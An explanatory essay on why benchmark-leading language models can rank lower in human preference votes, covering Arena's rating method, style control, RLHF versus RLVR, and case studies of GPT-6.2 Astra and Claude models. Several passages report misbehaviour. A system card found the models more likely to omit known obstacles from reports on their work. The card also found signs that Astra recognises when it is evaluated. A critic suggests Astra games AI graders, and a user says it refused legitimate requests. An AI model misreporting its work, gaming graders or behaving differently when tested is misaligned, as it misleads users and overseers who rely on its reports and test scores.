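# Why AI models that lead objective tests can rank lower in human judgement

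## What is measured, and the explanations on offer

Developers and outside evaluators have two broad ways to assess a new large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can count how many questions with known answers it gets right, or they can show people its answers alongside another model's and ask which they prefer. The two methods mostly agree when models differ greatly in ability, but they agree less well among the leading models. A recent example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommended for users' hardest projects. It scored very high on tests, but in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged most of the user feedback to be negative.

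People who follow the field have offered at least seven explanations for gaps between test results and human judgement. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the tests produce their scores, how votes become a rating, and what developers reward during training.

### Tests with a key and verdicts without one

An objective test is one that a fixed key, a program or a rule can score without relying on anyone's taste. For example, a mathematics test might ask for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13. A marking program gives the model a point if its final answer is 9, whether the working is elegant or barely readable. In programming tests, the marker runs the model's code on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Only the marking is objective. People still chose the questions, partly because a program could mark them.

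Human judgement is a person's verdict on which answer, text or piece of work is better, or on whether it is good enough to use. Suppose a job applicant asks two assistants for a cover letter, reads both without knowing which assistant wrote which, and picks the one she would rather send. There is no answer key, and the letter she picks might be wrong for another applicant or a different firm. "Better" and "good enough" are separate verdicts, since she may prefer one letter and still rewrite half of it.

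In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also divide tests into those that rely on a known correct answer and those that rely on human preference. They say fixed tests with an answer key are popular partly because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them. They object that the questions are not open-ended, that the test material can leak into a model's training data, and that many complex tasks have no definitive answer.

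Some tests use another language model to mark the answers. This is close to ordinary marking if the model only checks answers against a key. But if it picks the better of two essays, the score is an imitation of human taste and does not belong with the objective tests, however exact the number looks.

### Whose judgement

Most published human rankings come from casual voters. The best-known voting site is Arena, which the research group LMSYS launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which was later called LMArena. Arena's *FAQ* describes voters ranging from students and enthusiasts to researchers and developers, and presents this breadth as a strength because the site wants "not just expert opinion". Voters ask whatever they like and have little at stake in the answer. In the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed in January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns and the average answer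 was 269 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Such voters can judge which answer reads better, but they are poorly placed to notice errors such as a wrong drug dose.

Paying users work with a model for weeks on their own tasks, so they find out things that one exchange rarely shows, such as whether it stops halfway through a long job or does things nobody asked for. They also know its name, price and reputation, so their verdicts are not blind. According to thezvi, the company Every judges models in much the same way, but before release, when its team of 30 tries each one on the team's own coding, writing and design work.

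Then there are experts in a field, such as a doctor reading a diagnosis or a programmer deciding whether to accept a change to code she maintains. They can check what others have to take on trust, but they are few and expensive, and they have tastes of their own. (The "Arena Expert" ranking is something else. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) defines it by the difficulty of the prompts, the hardest 5.5% or so, and not by the qualifications of the voters.)

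These groups do disagree, though how often is unsettled. Chiang and colleagues reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but that was with 2023 models. Even with good agreement on average, crowd and experts could still disagree often when two answers are nearly equal or a mistake is hard to spot.

### From votes to a preference rating

A visitor to Arena types a request, and the site picks two models to answer it side by side, labelled A and B. If one exchange is not enough to decide, the visitor can ask more. The visitor can then vote for either model, call it a tie or reject both, and learns which models they were only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Chiang and colleagues chose paired comparisons because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one marking scale, and much easier to ask each person which of two answers is better.

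The site then has to turn a heap of separate votes into one ranking. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for contests between pairs. Each language model gets a single number R, its preference rating, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 100 points above B's, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the votes between them. A gap of 10 points corresponds to 51%, a gap of 200 to 76%, and a gap of 400 to 91%. Adding 500 to every rating would leave these predictions unchanged, so a rating is meaningful only in comparison with others on the same list.

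The software uses all the votes together to find the ratings that make those votes most probable. Chess federations use the related Elo system, which adjusts a player's rating after each game. Arena also used Elo at first, but switched to Bradley-Terry because, according to Chiang and colleagues, it gives better statistical estimates. That seems right for this purpose, since a fixed version of a language model doesn't improve or decline as a chess player does, so there is no reason to give its latest battles extra weight.

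Every rating has a margin of error. In a sample run in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's published rating code, Grok 4 is rated 1093 (95% interval 1078 to 1108) and OpenAI's o3 is rated 1079 (1073 to 1086). With a 14-point lead, Grok 4 would be expected to win 52% of votes against o3, and the two intervals overlap. Under Chiang and colleagues' ranking rule, one model ranks below another only if its whole interval lies below the other's, so several models can share first place.

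The rating is also an average over whoever voted and whatever they asked. A 64% share could mean that nearly everyone leans slightly towards A, or that about two thirds of voters strongly prefer it and the rest strongly dislike it, and the rating doesn't show which.

### Style control

People may vote for an answer because it is correct, or because it is long and neatly laid out. *Does style matter?* (2024), from Arena's founders at LMSYS, introduced style control, which tries to separate the two by estimating what the ratings would be if answers did not differ in length and formatting.

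The adjustment adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model. Written in terms of the odds that A wins (the chance that it wins divided by the chance that it loses), the extended model is:

ln(odds that A wins) = (ln 10 / 400) × (R_A − R_B) + w1 × length + w2 × headers + w3 × lists + w4 × bold

Here "length" means the difference in length between the two answers in that battle, and the other three terms are the differences in how many headers, lists and pieces of bold text they contain. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values, so 20 extra tokens count for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then puts all four terms on a common scale.

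The software estimates the weights w1 to w4 from the votes, together with the ratings R. This is possible because the same model's answer is longer than its rival's in some battles and shorter in others. If the model wins more often when its answer is longer, the length weight goes up. The adjusted ranking orders the models by R, which describes how they would compare if all four differences were zero.

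LMSYS's weights of August 2024 were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Suppose models A and B have equal ratings, and A's answer is longer by one standard deviation (a typical amount for the battles in the data) but otherwise formatted like B's. The odds on A are then e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, which gives A 56% of the votes. A lead of about 43 rating points would have the same effect. The weights describe one group of voters at one time, so another site has to estimate its own.

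*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival voting site that also applies it. A reader comparing two Arena rankings therefore needs to know whether both are adjusted for style.

The method can only remove the effect of features that somebody has counted, and an answer can flatter the user or take a warm tone without adding a header or a bullet point. Arena later built an experimental extension that counts emojis and has a language model sort each answer's tone into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. Flattery itself is still not among the features. Neither is clarity, which is harder to count and whose effect most people would not want to remove anyway.

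Correcting for length can also remove too much, because a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps may be both longer and better. If voters reward the explanation, part of its merit is counted in the length weight, and a model that explains things well loses rating points it deserved. As LMSYS acknowledges, the votes alone cannot show how much this happens, because nobody assigned long and short answers at random. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to cancel an advantage that some of its voters gave to whichever answer was on the left. That correction is harmless because the side of the screen has nothing to do with quality, but correcting for length is riskier because longer answers are sometimes better.

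### What developers reward in training

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. All later training is called post-training. Developers first show the model examples of requests with good answers, which it learns to imitate. They then have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This last stage is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

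In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward represents what people prefer. Paid raters or users compare pairs of answers, much as Arena's voters do. Training needs far more scores than people could supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human choices and score answers in place of a person. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula here too, with the reward model's score for an answer taking the place of a rating. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that this use is less straightforward than ranking chatbots. A chatbot on Arena collects thousands of votes, but a newly generated answer has none, so the reward model has to estimate its score from the text.

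In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the model's answer is correct. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and going over the same questions again, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes. The first models to succeed with this training were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which are reasoning models that write a long chain of working before the final answer.

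| | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what gives the reward | People, or more often a reward model trained on their choices | A program that compares the answer with a key or runs tests on it |
| Form of the reward | A score for how much people would probably like the answer | Usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, sometimes partial credit |
| Suitable tasks | Explaining, advising, writing, tone | Mathematics, code, instructions precise enough to check |
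| Example from Lambert | Explain opportunity cost | Add up the prime numbers below 20 (the answer is 77) |
| What can go wrong | The model learns to please the reward model where that model is a poor copy of people | The model gets no reward for any quality that the program doesn't check |

Developers use both kinds of training. Lambert notes that reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF, so the question about any given model is how much of each it received and how good that training was. Companies seldom publish the proportions.

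In both RLVR exercises and objective tests, a model is given a problem and a program marks its answer. The link between RLHF and human judgement is less direct, because most of the rewards come from a reward model that predicts people's choices. LMArena has asked how anyone can know whether to trust a reward model that guides training runs costing hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

### Seven explanations

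The table lists each explanation with one observation that would support it and one that would weaken it. No single observation would be decisive.

| Explanation | Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable-task | The gap arises because training effort goes to tasks whose results a program can verify. | A new version improves at mathematics and code while its prose stands still or gets worse. | The gap is as wide for a model that had little RLVR. |
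| Style | The gap arises from length, formatting, tone and wording, and not from what the model can do. | Rewriting the answers, with their content unchanged, closes the gap. | The gap remains when both models' answers have the same length, layout and tone. |
| Selection | The gap arises because developers choose data, training tasks and model versions by their scores on known evaluations. | The model's lead shrinks on new questions of the same kind. | The lead holds on tests written after the model was finished. |
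| Partial-test | The gap arises because objective tests check only some of the qualities that people judge. | Reviewers reject work that passed the tests, and give reasons the tests did not cover. | Tests that cover the missing qualities still put the same model first. |
| Judge-limit | The gap arises because people cannot see, or do not check, the differences that objective tests detect. | The gap closes when the judges are experts with time to check. | Careful experts rate the model as low as casual voters do, or lower. |
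| Weak-signal | The gap arises because the preference data and reward models used in training capture taste poorly. | Training on choices by better judges, with the method unchanged, produces answers that people prefer. | The reward model predicts new human choices well, and people still dislike the trained model's answers. |
| Statistical | The gap is what any two imperfectly correlated measures show when one looks only at the leaders on one of them. | Leaders in human ratings fall short on tests by a similar amount. | The gap is much larger than the correlation predicts, or keeps following one kind of training. |

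The statistical explanation, the least familiar of these, is that when test scores and human ratings are imperfectly correlated, models with exceptional test scores tend to have less exceptional ratings. Suppose the correlation across models is 0.7, which is fairly high, and the relation is linear. A model two standard deviations above the average on tests would then be, on average, only 1.4 standard deviations above it in human ratings (0.7 times 2). A rival with a lower test score will often be rated higher. In such a case nothing has gone wrong with the model or its training, and any specific cause proposed for the drop would be spurious. Anyone asking why people like a test's top scorer less than expected should subtract this effect before explaining the rest.

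Developers can select a model version by human votes as well as by test scores. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer may try several unreleased versions of a model on the site under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. If ten versions were equally good, one would still come out on top by chance, and its score would overstate its quality. The policy partly guards against this by marking a score as preliminary until the released model has gathered enough new votes. Selection can therefore inflate a model's standing in either tests or human votes, depending on which the developer used to choose the version.

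The seven explanations are compatible. A developer might put most of its effort into checkable tasks and also have a poor reward model, and the result might be terse, cluttered prose that voters mark down for its style. The checkable-task, weak-signal and style explanations would then all be true of the same model, each describing a different part of how the low ranking came about. Even the judge-limit explanation, in which people miss something, and the partial-test explanation, in which the tests do, can both be true, for different tasks or for different faults in one answer. For example, a voter may overlook a wrong figure in a report but be right that the report is unreadable.

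## GPT-6.2 Astra: high test scores and poor reviews

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, along with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. Astra did well on most of the tests that outsiders ran. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that Astra scored 62 on its index, which combines many tests. That was five points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's lead depends on its effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to thezvi, Fable leads at its maximum setting but ties with Astra one step down.

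Astra was also the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover by trial and error. For that score, it ran in software that used OpenAI's own methods to choose what stayed in the model's context during a long game. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, which is identical for every developer, so nearly 30 points came from the software around it. People who use Astra at work use it through different software from either of these.

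OpenAI's own comparisons also favored Astra. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost. The comparison is not quite even, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), because OpenAI ran Astra one step below its maximum effort and Fable at the maximum, and Astra's score covers 122 tasks while Fable's covers 113. These differences might explain some of the cost gap, but this test is not the only evidence that Astra is very capable.

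Reviewers were much less impressed. At Every, a company that tries each new model on its own work, nobody loved Astra and nobody who tried it switched back to it. The team called it a step back for writing. In design it had good defaults but couldn't vary them, and in coding it stopped too soon when asked to build something from start to finish. thezvi had never seen Every so negative about a leading model, and most of the other reactions he gathered were also unfavourable. He summarised Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. In his launch message, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new models very smart but said the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with" and would prioritise that in the next releases.

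Even before GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's models had a reputation for doing better in standardised tests than in human preferences. Souissi (2026) called this a paradox in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, a week before Astra's launch.

### What users complained about

The first complaint thezvi makes is that Astra can solve extremely hard problems and still fail to work out what the user wanted. Tests seldom measure that ability, because the test writer has to decide what counts as a correct result and usually tells the model. OpenAI reports that Astra's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, is more than double Fable's. Each assignment in that test comes with a detailed brief, and the work has to meet every requirement in it. A colleague is more likely to ask "could you look over this contract before Thursday" without saying whether she wants the typos fixed or the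 liability clause rewritten. The complaint therefore fits the partial-test explanation.

A favourable review is also consistent with the idea that Astra has trouble guessing wishes that users haven't stated. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT’s new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, the reviewer asked for a website to organise a family of about five. She listed every feature in her prompt and told Astra not to ask follow-up questions, to test the result, and to report anything it couldn't verify. She said she would actually use the site, but this was one success with one prompt.

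OpenAI and Every disagree about Astra's writing. OpenAI says Astra's documents "read less like AI", with less filler and fewer generic takeaways. Both could be right if they mean different kinds of writing. OpenAI says it trained Astra to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow a client's template and the conventions of fields such as law and accounting. It is much easier to check whether a memo follows a template than whether an essay is worth reading, so training could make a model better at memos and worse at essays, as the checkable-task explanation predicts. Every's remark about design may have a similar cause, since training that keeps rewarding one good layout does little to preserve others. This is conjecture, because OpenAI has not said how it divided the training. It did admit to a problem with writing in an earlier model, GPT-5.2.

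Some of the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra's writing may be about its brevity, in which case the style explanation would apply to them. Search Engine Journal compared OpenAI's prompting guides for the two models and reports that GPT-6 Astra tended to give detailed answers with lists and tables, while GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default. OpenAI advises developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise" when they move to the new model. Anyone who kept those instructions was asking an already concise model for even shorter answers, and may have blamed the model for the result.

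In line with Every's complaint that Astra stops too soon, OpenAI says in the same guide that Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests prompting it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, keep going, and ask only when the job changes substantially, when the model is stuck, or when a decision belongs to the user.

The same caution has earned Astra high marks elsewhere. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it first on their new test of 206 tasks from fields such as finance, biology and chip design. Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment tasks, which test roughly whether a model acts as it should on someone's behalf. The previous best, Fable 5.2, scored 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak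 personal data. Asking first is right when a patient's records are at stake, but it is maddening for someone who has left the model to finish a website. The partial-test explanation fits here too, because the test covers a situation in which asking first is welcome, unlike the one in which Every's team encountered it.

Every may simply have meant that Astra treated unfinished software as finished. In that case, the coding test results are partly consistent with the reviews. Artificial Analysis found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on its index for coding agents (models that carry out programming work by themselves), and Kan and colleagues called the model bad at software engineering in the same headline that ranked it first. GPT-6 Astra had a similar profile. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported for the research institute Epoch AI that it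 had set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. So part of the apparent gap comes from comparing an overall score, raised by science and mathematics, with opinions about coding.

thezvi has a darker complaint as well. He thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will regard highly, which may not be what the user asked for, and that its jobs therefore tend to grow. If the language model that marks its work in training likes thoroughness, an unrequested extra section earns points, and later some user has to read it and delete it. The weak-signal explanation covers this well, since the grader would be a poor copy of the person it stands in for.

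OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanied the launch, provides some indirect support. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A grader who sees only the report may prefer it without the obstacles, but a user runs into them later. OpenAI also found more signs that Astra recognises when it is being evaluated. If Astra behaves better when it does, its test scores will overstate how well it works in ordinary use. Neither finding shows that graders caused the problem, and OpenAI reported that the new models did about as well as the old one on most alignment tests.

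### How shorthand gets into the final answer

OpenAI says in its guide, as Search Engine Journal reports, that Astra's final answer after a longer task can contain abbreviations, jargon or shorthand from the model's reasoning or from other agents. The guide's advice addresses this fault but not its cause, so one has to infer the cause from how this kind of model writes and how developers train it.

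Suppose a shopkeeper asks the model why her website charges some customers twice. The model works on it for an hour and finds three possible faults, which it labels P1, P2 and P3 to save space. It calls the code that retries failed payments the "r-path". Then it tells her, "P2 confirmed, r-path now idempotent, P3 out of scope." The message is accurate and the double charges have stopped, but she can't tell what happened.

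When the model writes its final answer, it is continuing a text that includes an hour of working. The working uses "P2" as the name of the fault throughout, so "P2" is a very likely next word. A human programmer might make the same mistake, but she would usually remember that the shopkeeper hasn't seen her notes. The model will take this into account only if it has learned to.

Training on the final result alone wouldn't teach it. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 if the double charges stop and 0 if they don't. In one common method, the training software compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for several attempts at the same task, then makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely. If six of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.75, so each success counts +0.25 and each failure −0.75.

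Now suppose four of the eight attempts end in shorthand and four in plain English. If the wording has no bearing on whether the repair works, each group of four will typically have three successes and one failure. The total for either group is:

3 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.75 = 0

Training then doesn't push the model towards or away from shorthand. More tasks of the same kind won't help, because the program never checks the message.

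It could also make matters worse. Shorthand may help the model reason by fitting more steps into a limited space. If all four attempts with shorthand succeed and only two of the plain ones do, the shorthand group's total is +1 and the plain group's is −1. The software then makes everything in the successful attempts more likely, including their final messages, although only the shorthand in the reasoning helped. A penalty for length would also encourage shorthand. OpenAI advertises that Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, 22% fewer on one internal test, but has not said whether it rewarded brevity in training.

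To get rid of the habit, a developer has to reward the message itself, as judged by someone who hasn't seen the working. Paid raters could judge it, or a reward model that sees only the request and the answer. But a reward model might still give full marks to "r-path now idempotent" if it can decode the phrase. OpenAI suggests instructing Astra to write a self-contained answer, without shorthand, for a reader who hasn't followed the work. If that instruction is enough, Astra can write plainly but doesn't by default.

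Guessing is a related case. Artificial Analysis found that Astra, at maximum effort, guessed at 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Accuracy scores don't expose this fault, but a test that counts wrong guesses does, so the partial-test explanation describes a limit of the tests people rely on, not of testing in general.

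### The people who liked it

Users with hard problems in mathematics and science were often delighted. thezvi quotes one who had worked on a mathematics project with Claude Opus 5.5 for two months before Astra finished it, and another who found that Astra could prove things Opus 5.5 couldn't. These users can state exactly what they want, and many can check what they get, so their enthusiasm lends some support to the judge-limit explanation. But that explanation doesn't help explain Every's verdict on writing. A team that writes and edits for its own purposes is well placed to judge prose, and it is unclear what merit its members could have missed.

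Users also disagreed about Astra's prose. One programmer considered it as intelligent as the leading Claude models, with worse judgement but much clearer writing. Another user called its thoughts detailed, incisive and readable. Opinions may differ simply because explaining a bug clearly and drafting an essay are different skills.

Several of thezvi's correspondents avoid the problem by using Astra through another model, often Claude, which passes it tasks and reads the results. One refuses to use OpenAI's coding tool any other way. Another recommends the arrangement for hard science, mathematics and engineering, provided the main model keeps Astra from going into unnecessary detail. Astra still solves the problems, but the other model handles the parts people complain about, interpreting the request and writing the final message. There would be little reason to do this if Astra were simply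 less able than its scores suggest. A handful of users is thin evidence, but it suggests that Astra's main weakness is in communicating with users.

### How far to trust the reviews

The reviews appeared within about ten days of the launch. People with strong feelings are the most likely to post reviews, and thezvi chose which ones to print. The reviewers also knew which model they were using, and many had probably read Altman's remark before judging it. Every's verdict is harder to dismiss as self-selection, because the same team reviews successive releases and was unusually harsh about this one. Even so, "nobody switched back" also depends on the rival model, since Astra could have improved a good deal and still not won anyone over from a better one.

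Habits formed on other models can distort opinions in either direction. Prompts written for other models may have made Astra look too terse, and ChatGPT users may never hear of OpenAI's suggested prompts, which are meant for developers. Conversely, one satisfied user wondered whether Astra did well only because it had none of Claude's memories of him. The model may also have changed since the first reviews. A user who works on mathematics found it basically unusable at first because it refused his requests, but good after an update.

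Blind votes avoid some of these problems. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, gives figures for 23 to 29 November from the rankings for front-end development (building the visible part of a website or app) and agents. The agent ranking includes a figure for steerability, roughly how well users can direct the model. The table shows these figures alongside the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis.

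| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 57 | 62 | above 62 at maximum effort |
| Arena front-end rating | 1764 ±8 | 1761 ±14 | 1822 ±15 |
| Arena agents, net improvement | 14.64% ±2.04 | 13.91% ±2.9 | 27.44% ±3 |
| Arena agents, steerability | 13.98% ±1.82 | 10.68% ±2.8 | 24.16% ±2.18 |

The index rose by five points, but the votes hardly changed. Allowing for the margins of error, GPT-6.2 Astra would win between 47% and 52% of front-end votes against its predecessor. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it builds front ends that look and work better, but it doesn't show a sharp decline either. The coding-agent score was also flat, so there is little gap between tests and votes to explain for software. Steerability fell by 3.3 points, which is about the margin of error on the difference, so the fall may be chance.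 It is also consistent with thezvi's complaint about misread requests.

People also rate the models on AA-3D, Artificial Analysis' test of interactive 3D scenes, where Astra came first with 1318, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 1271. If the scale works like Arena's, human graders would prefer Astra's scene to Fable's about 57% of the time. Fable leads Astra by 61 points on Arena's front-end ranking and would take about 59% of the votes there. Artificial Analysis does not say whether its graders knew which model made each scene, so the AA-3D test may not have been blind. It is still a clear case of people ranking Astra first, and any explanation based on a general dislike of the model among human judges has to account for it.

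Blind votes on text answers would be the best check on the complaint about writing, but no rating from such votes had appeared for GPT-6.2 Astra in these rankings by 29 November. The model was not in the top ten for text on Arena (2026) on 22 November, and IT之家 did not report it as a new entry in either of its first two weeks. This need not mean a low rating, because Arena lists a model only once it has enough votes. Claude Fable 5.2 had 5,216 text votes in the week it joined the list, according to IT之家. The predecessor's rating is at most a hint of how the new model will do. GPT-6 Astra ranked 15th in one category of text votes on Arena, with a rating of 1527, 22 points behind the leader. If the new model does about as well, voters will prefer its answers to those of the highest-rated rival about 47% of the time, which would be a far milder verdict than Every's.

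## Claude on Arena's text leaderboard: higher test scores, unchanged votes

Anthropic's Claude models are a useful case because their test scores rose a good deal during 2026 while their ratings for text answers on Arena hardly moved. Comparing successive models from one company also leaves fewer possible explanations for a gap between test scores and votes, because these models have more in common than models from different companies.

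Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. IT之家 reported that their ratings on Arena's text leaderboard were 1503, 1504 and 1502 in the week of 23 to 29 November. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine the results of many tests into a single scale, Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 and Fable 5 scores 162.5. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on this index, so the 6.9-point gap between the two models amounts to about six months of progress.

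On some tests the change was much larger. Claude Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. According to the news site The Decoder, Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5's score of about 75% on that tier by 13 points.

### Ten models within 26 points

These were the ten highest text ratings in the last week of November, with 95% margins of error:

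| Place | Model and effort setting | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 |
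| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 |

Fable 5.2 ranks eighth but is only 25 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so voters would prefer Carbon's answer to Fable 5.2's about 54% of the time, or between 52% and 55% allowing for the margins of error. Only Carbon and Argon have intervals entirely above Fable 5.2's, so Fable 5.2 would share third place under the ranking rule that Chiang and colleagues described.

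Fable 5.2's eighth place is therefore less puzzling than its failure to beat Opus 4.6, which is nine months older. There are enough votes to estimate fairly precisely how the two compare: voters would choose Fable 5.2 over Opus 4.6 between 49% and 51% of the time. Fable 5.2 also ran at a higher effort setting, which should have helped it if voters value the extra reasoning.

The top ten makes Claude's record look steadier than it was. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May, ranked 30th with a rating of 1482, 21 points below Opus 4.6. Claude's text ratings fell and rose again during the year, ending about where they began.

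### Questions that are too easy

On much of what people ask, Fable 5.2's answers may be no better than Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.6 could already write a polite reply declining a wedding invitation, for example, and the ability to solve research mathematics doesn't improve that reply. The judge-limit explanation would account for the unchanged votes if Fable 5.2 gives better answers and voters don't notice.

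Arena's voters reject both answers less often than they used to. Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, looked at battles between the 25 best models on the site, where he works. Voters rejected both answers in 17–20% of these battles before reasoning models appeared, in about 12% after OpenAI's o1, and in about 9% in the latest period. A preference rating can't show this progress, because a win between two poor answers counts the same as a win between two good ones. The improvement was large in mathematics and smaller in creative writing, medicine, finance and law. Gostev warns that people now ask for harder things, so the figures may understate how much the models improved.

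The 9% figure suggests that two leading models often both give an acceptable answer, and that the vote then depends on taste. It is not the share of requests that models fail, because a voter who picks a winner may still be dissatisfied with it.

If models look alike on easy questions, their differences should be clearer on harder ones. Arena has two categories of harder questions that can test this. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) counted a question as hard if it met at least six of seven criteria, such as complexity, specificity and domain knowledge, and about 20% of questions did. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* put the share at about a third by late 2025 and introduced an expert category, which contained about 5.5% of questions.

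LMArena measured the rating gap between the first and thirtieth models in each category. It used samples with the same number of votes, because ratings based on fewer votes vary more by chance. The gap was 56 points on questions of all kinds, 66 on hard ones and 84 on expert ones. At those gaps, the first model would beat the thirtieth in 58% of votes on all questions and 62% on expert ones. This supports the idea that easy questions hide differences between models, although the effect is moderate.

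Particular pairs of models can compare very differently on general and expert questions. In December 2025, Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared Claude Opus 4.5 with xAI's Grok 4.1. On general questions, Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On expert questions, Opus 4.5 scored 1545 and Grok 4.1 scored 1440, a gap that would give Opus 65% of the votes between them. People who ask expert questions probably also know more about the subject, so the result doesn't separate the effect of harder questions from that of better judges.

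A calculation shows how much improvement an overall rating could hide. Suppose voters preferred Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.6 on 65% of expert questions and split evenly on everything else. Its overall share would be:

0.055 × 65% + 0.945 × 50% = 50.8%

That corresponds to a lead of about 6 points, which is less than the margin of error on Fable 5.2's rating. But if voters preferred it 65% of the time on all hard questions, a third of the total, its overall share would be 55% and its lead about 35 points, large enough that Arena's ratings would almost certainly show it. So Fable 5.2 may be much better on the hardest twentieth of questions, but voters can't be noticing a large improvement on a third of them.

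### Errors that voters miss

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that counts factual accuracy as well as votes. Its software takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into separate claims. It keeps the claims that someone could check on the web, and search agents (language models that look things up) estimate the probability that each one is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. By default, the combined ranking gives these comparisons a weight of 25% and human votes the other 75%.

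By the launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims. Text answers contained five checkable claims on average, and about 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would be entirely correct about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in answers to difficult questions, so the share of answers without errors is likely higher, but voters must still often see answers with a mistake.

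Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factual accuracy and votes. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply in the ranking as accuracy counted for more, so a model can evidently win votes with less accurate answers than its rivals'. This is good but not conclusive evidence for the judge-limit explanation in general, because a voter may notice a small error and still prefer the more useful answer, and the search agents also make mistakes.

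The explanation that voters overlook large improvements in accuracy fits Claude less well, because Arena found that Anthropic's models had stayed at about the same level of factual accuracy over the previous year. Opus 4.8, the model with the poor text rating, may be an exception. According to Arena, it was the first Opus model to be more factual than Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Voters may not have noticed that its claims were more reliable, or it may have become more accurate by leaving out things they wanted to know.

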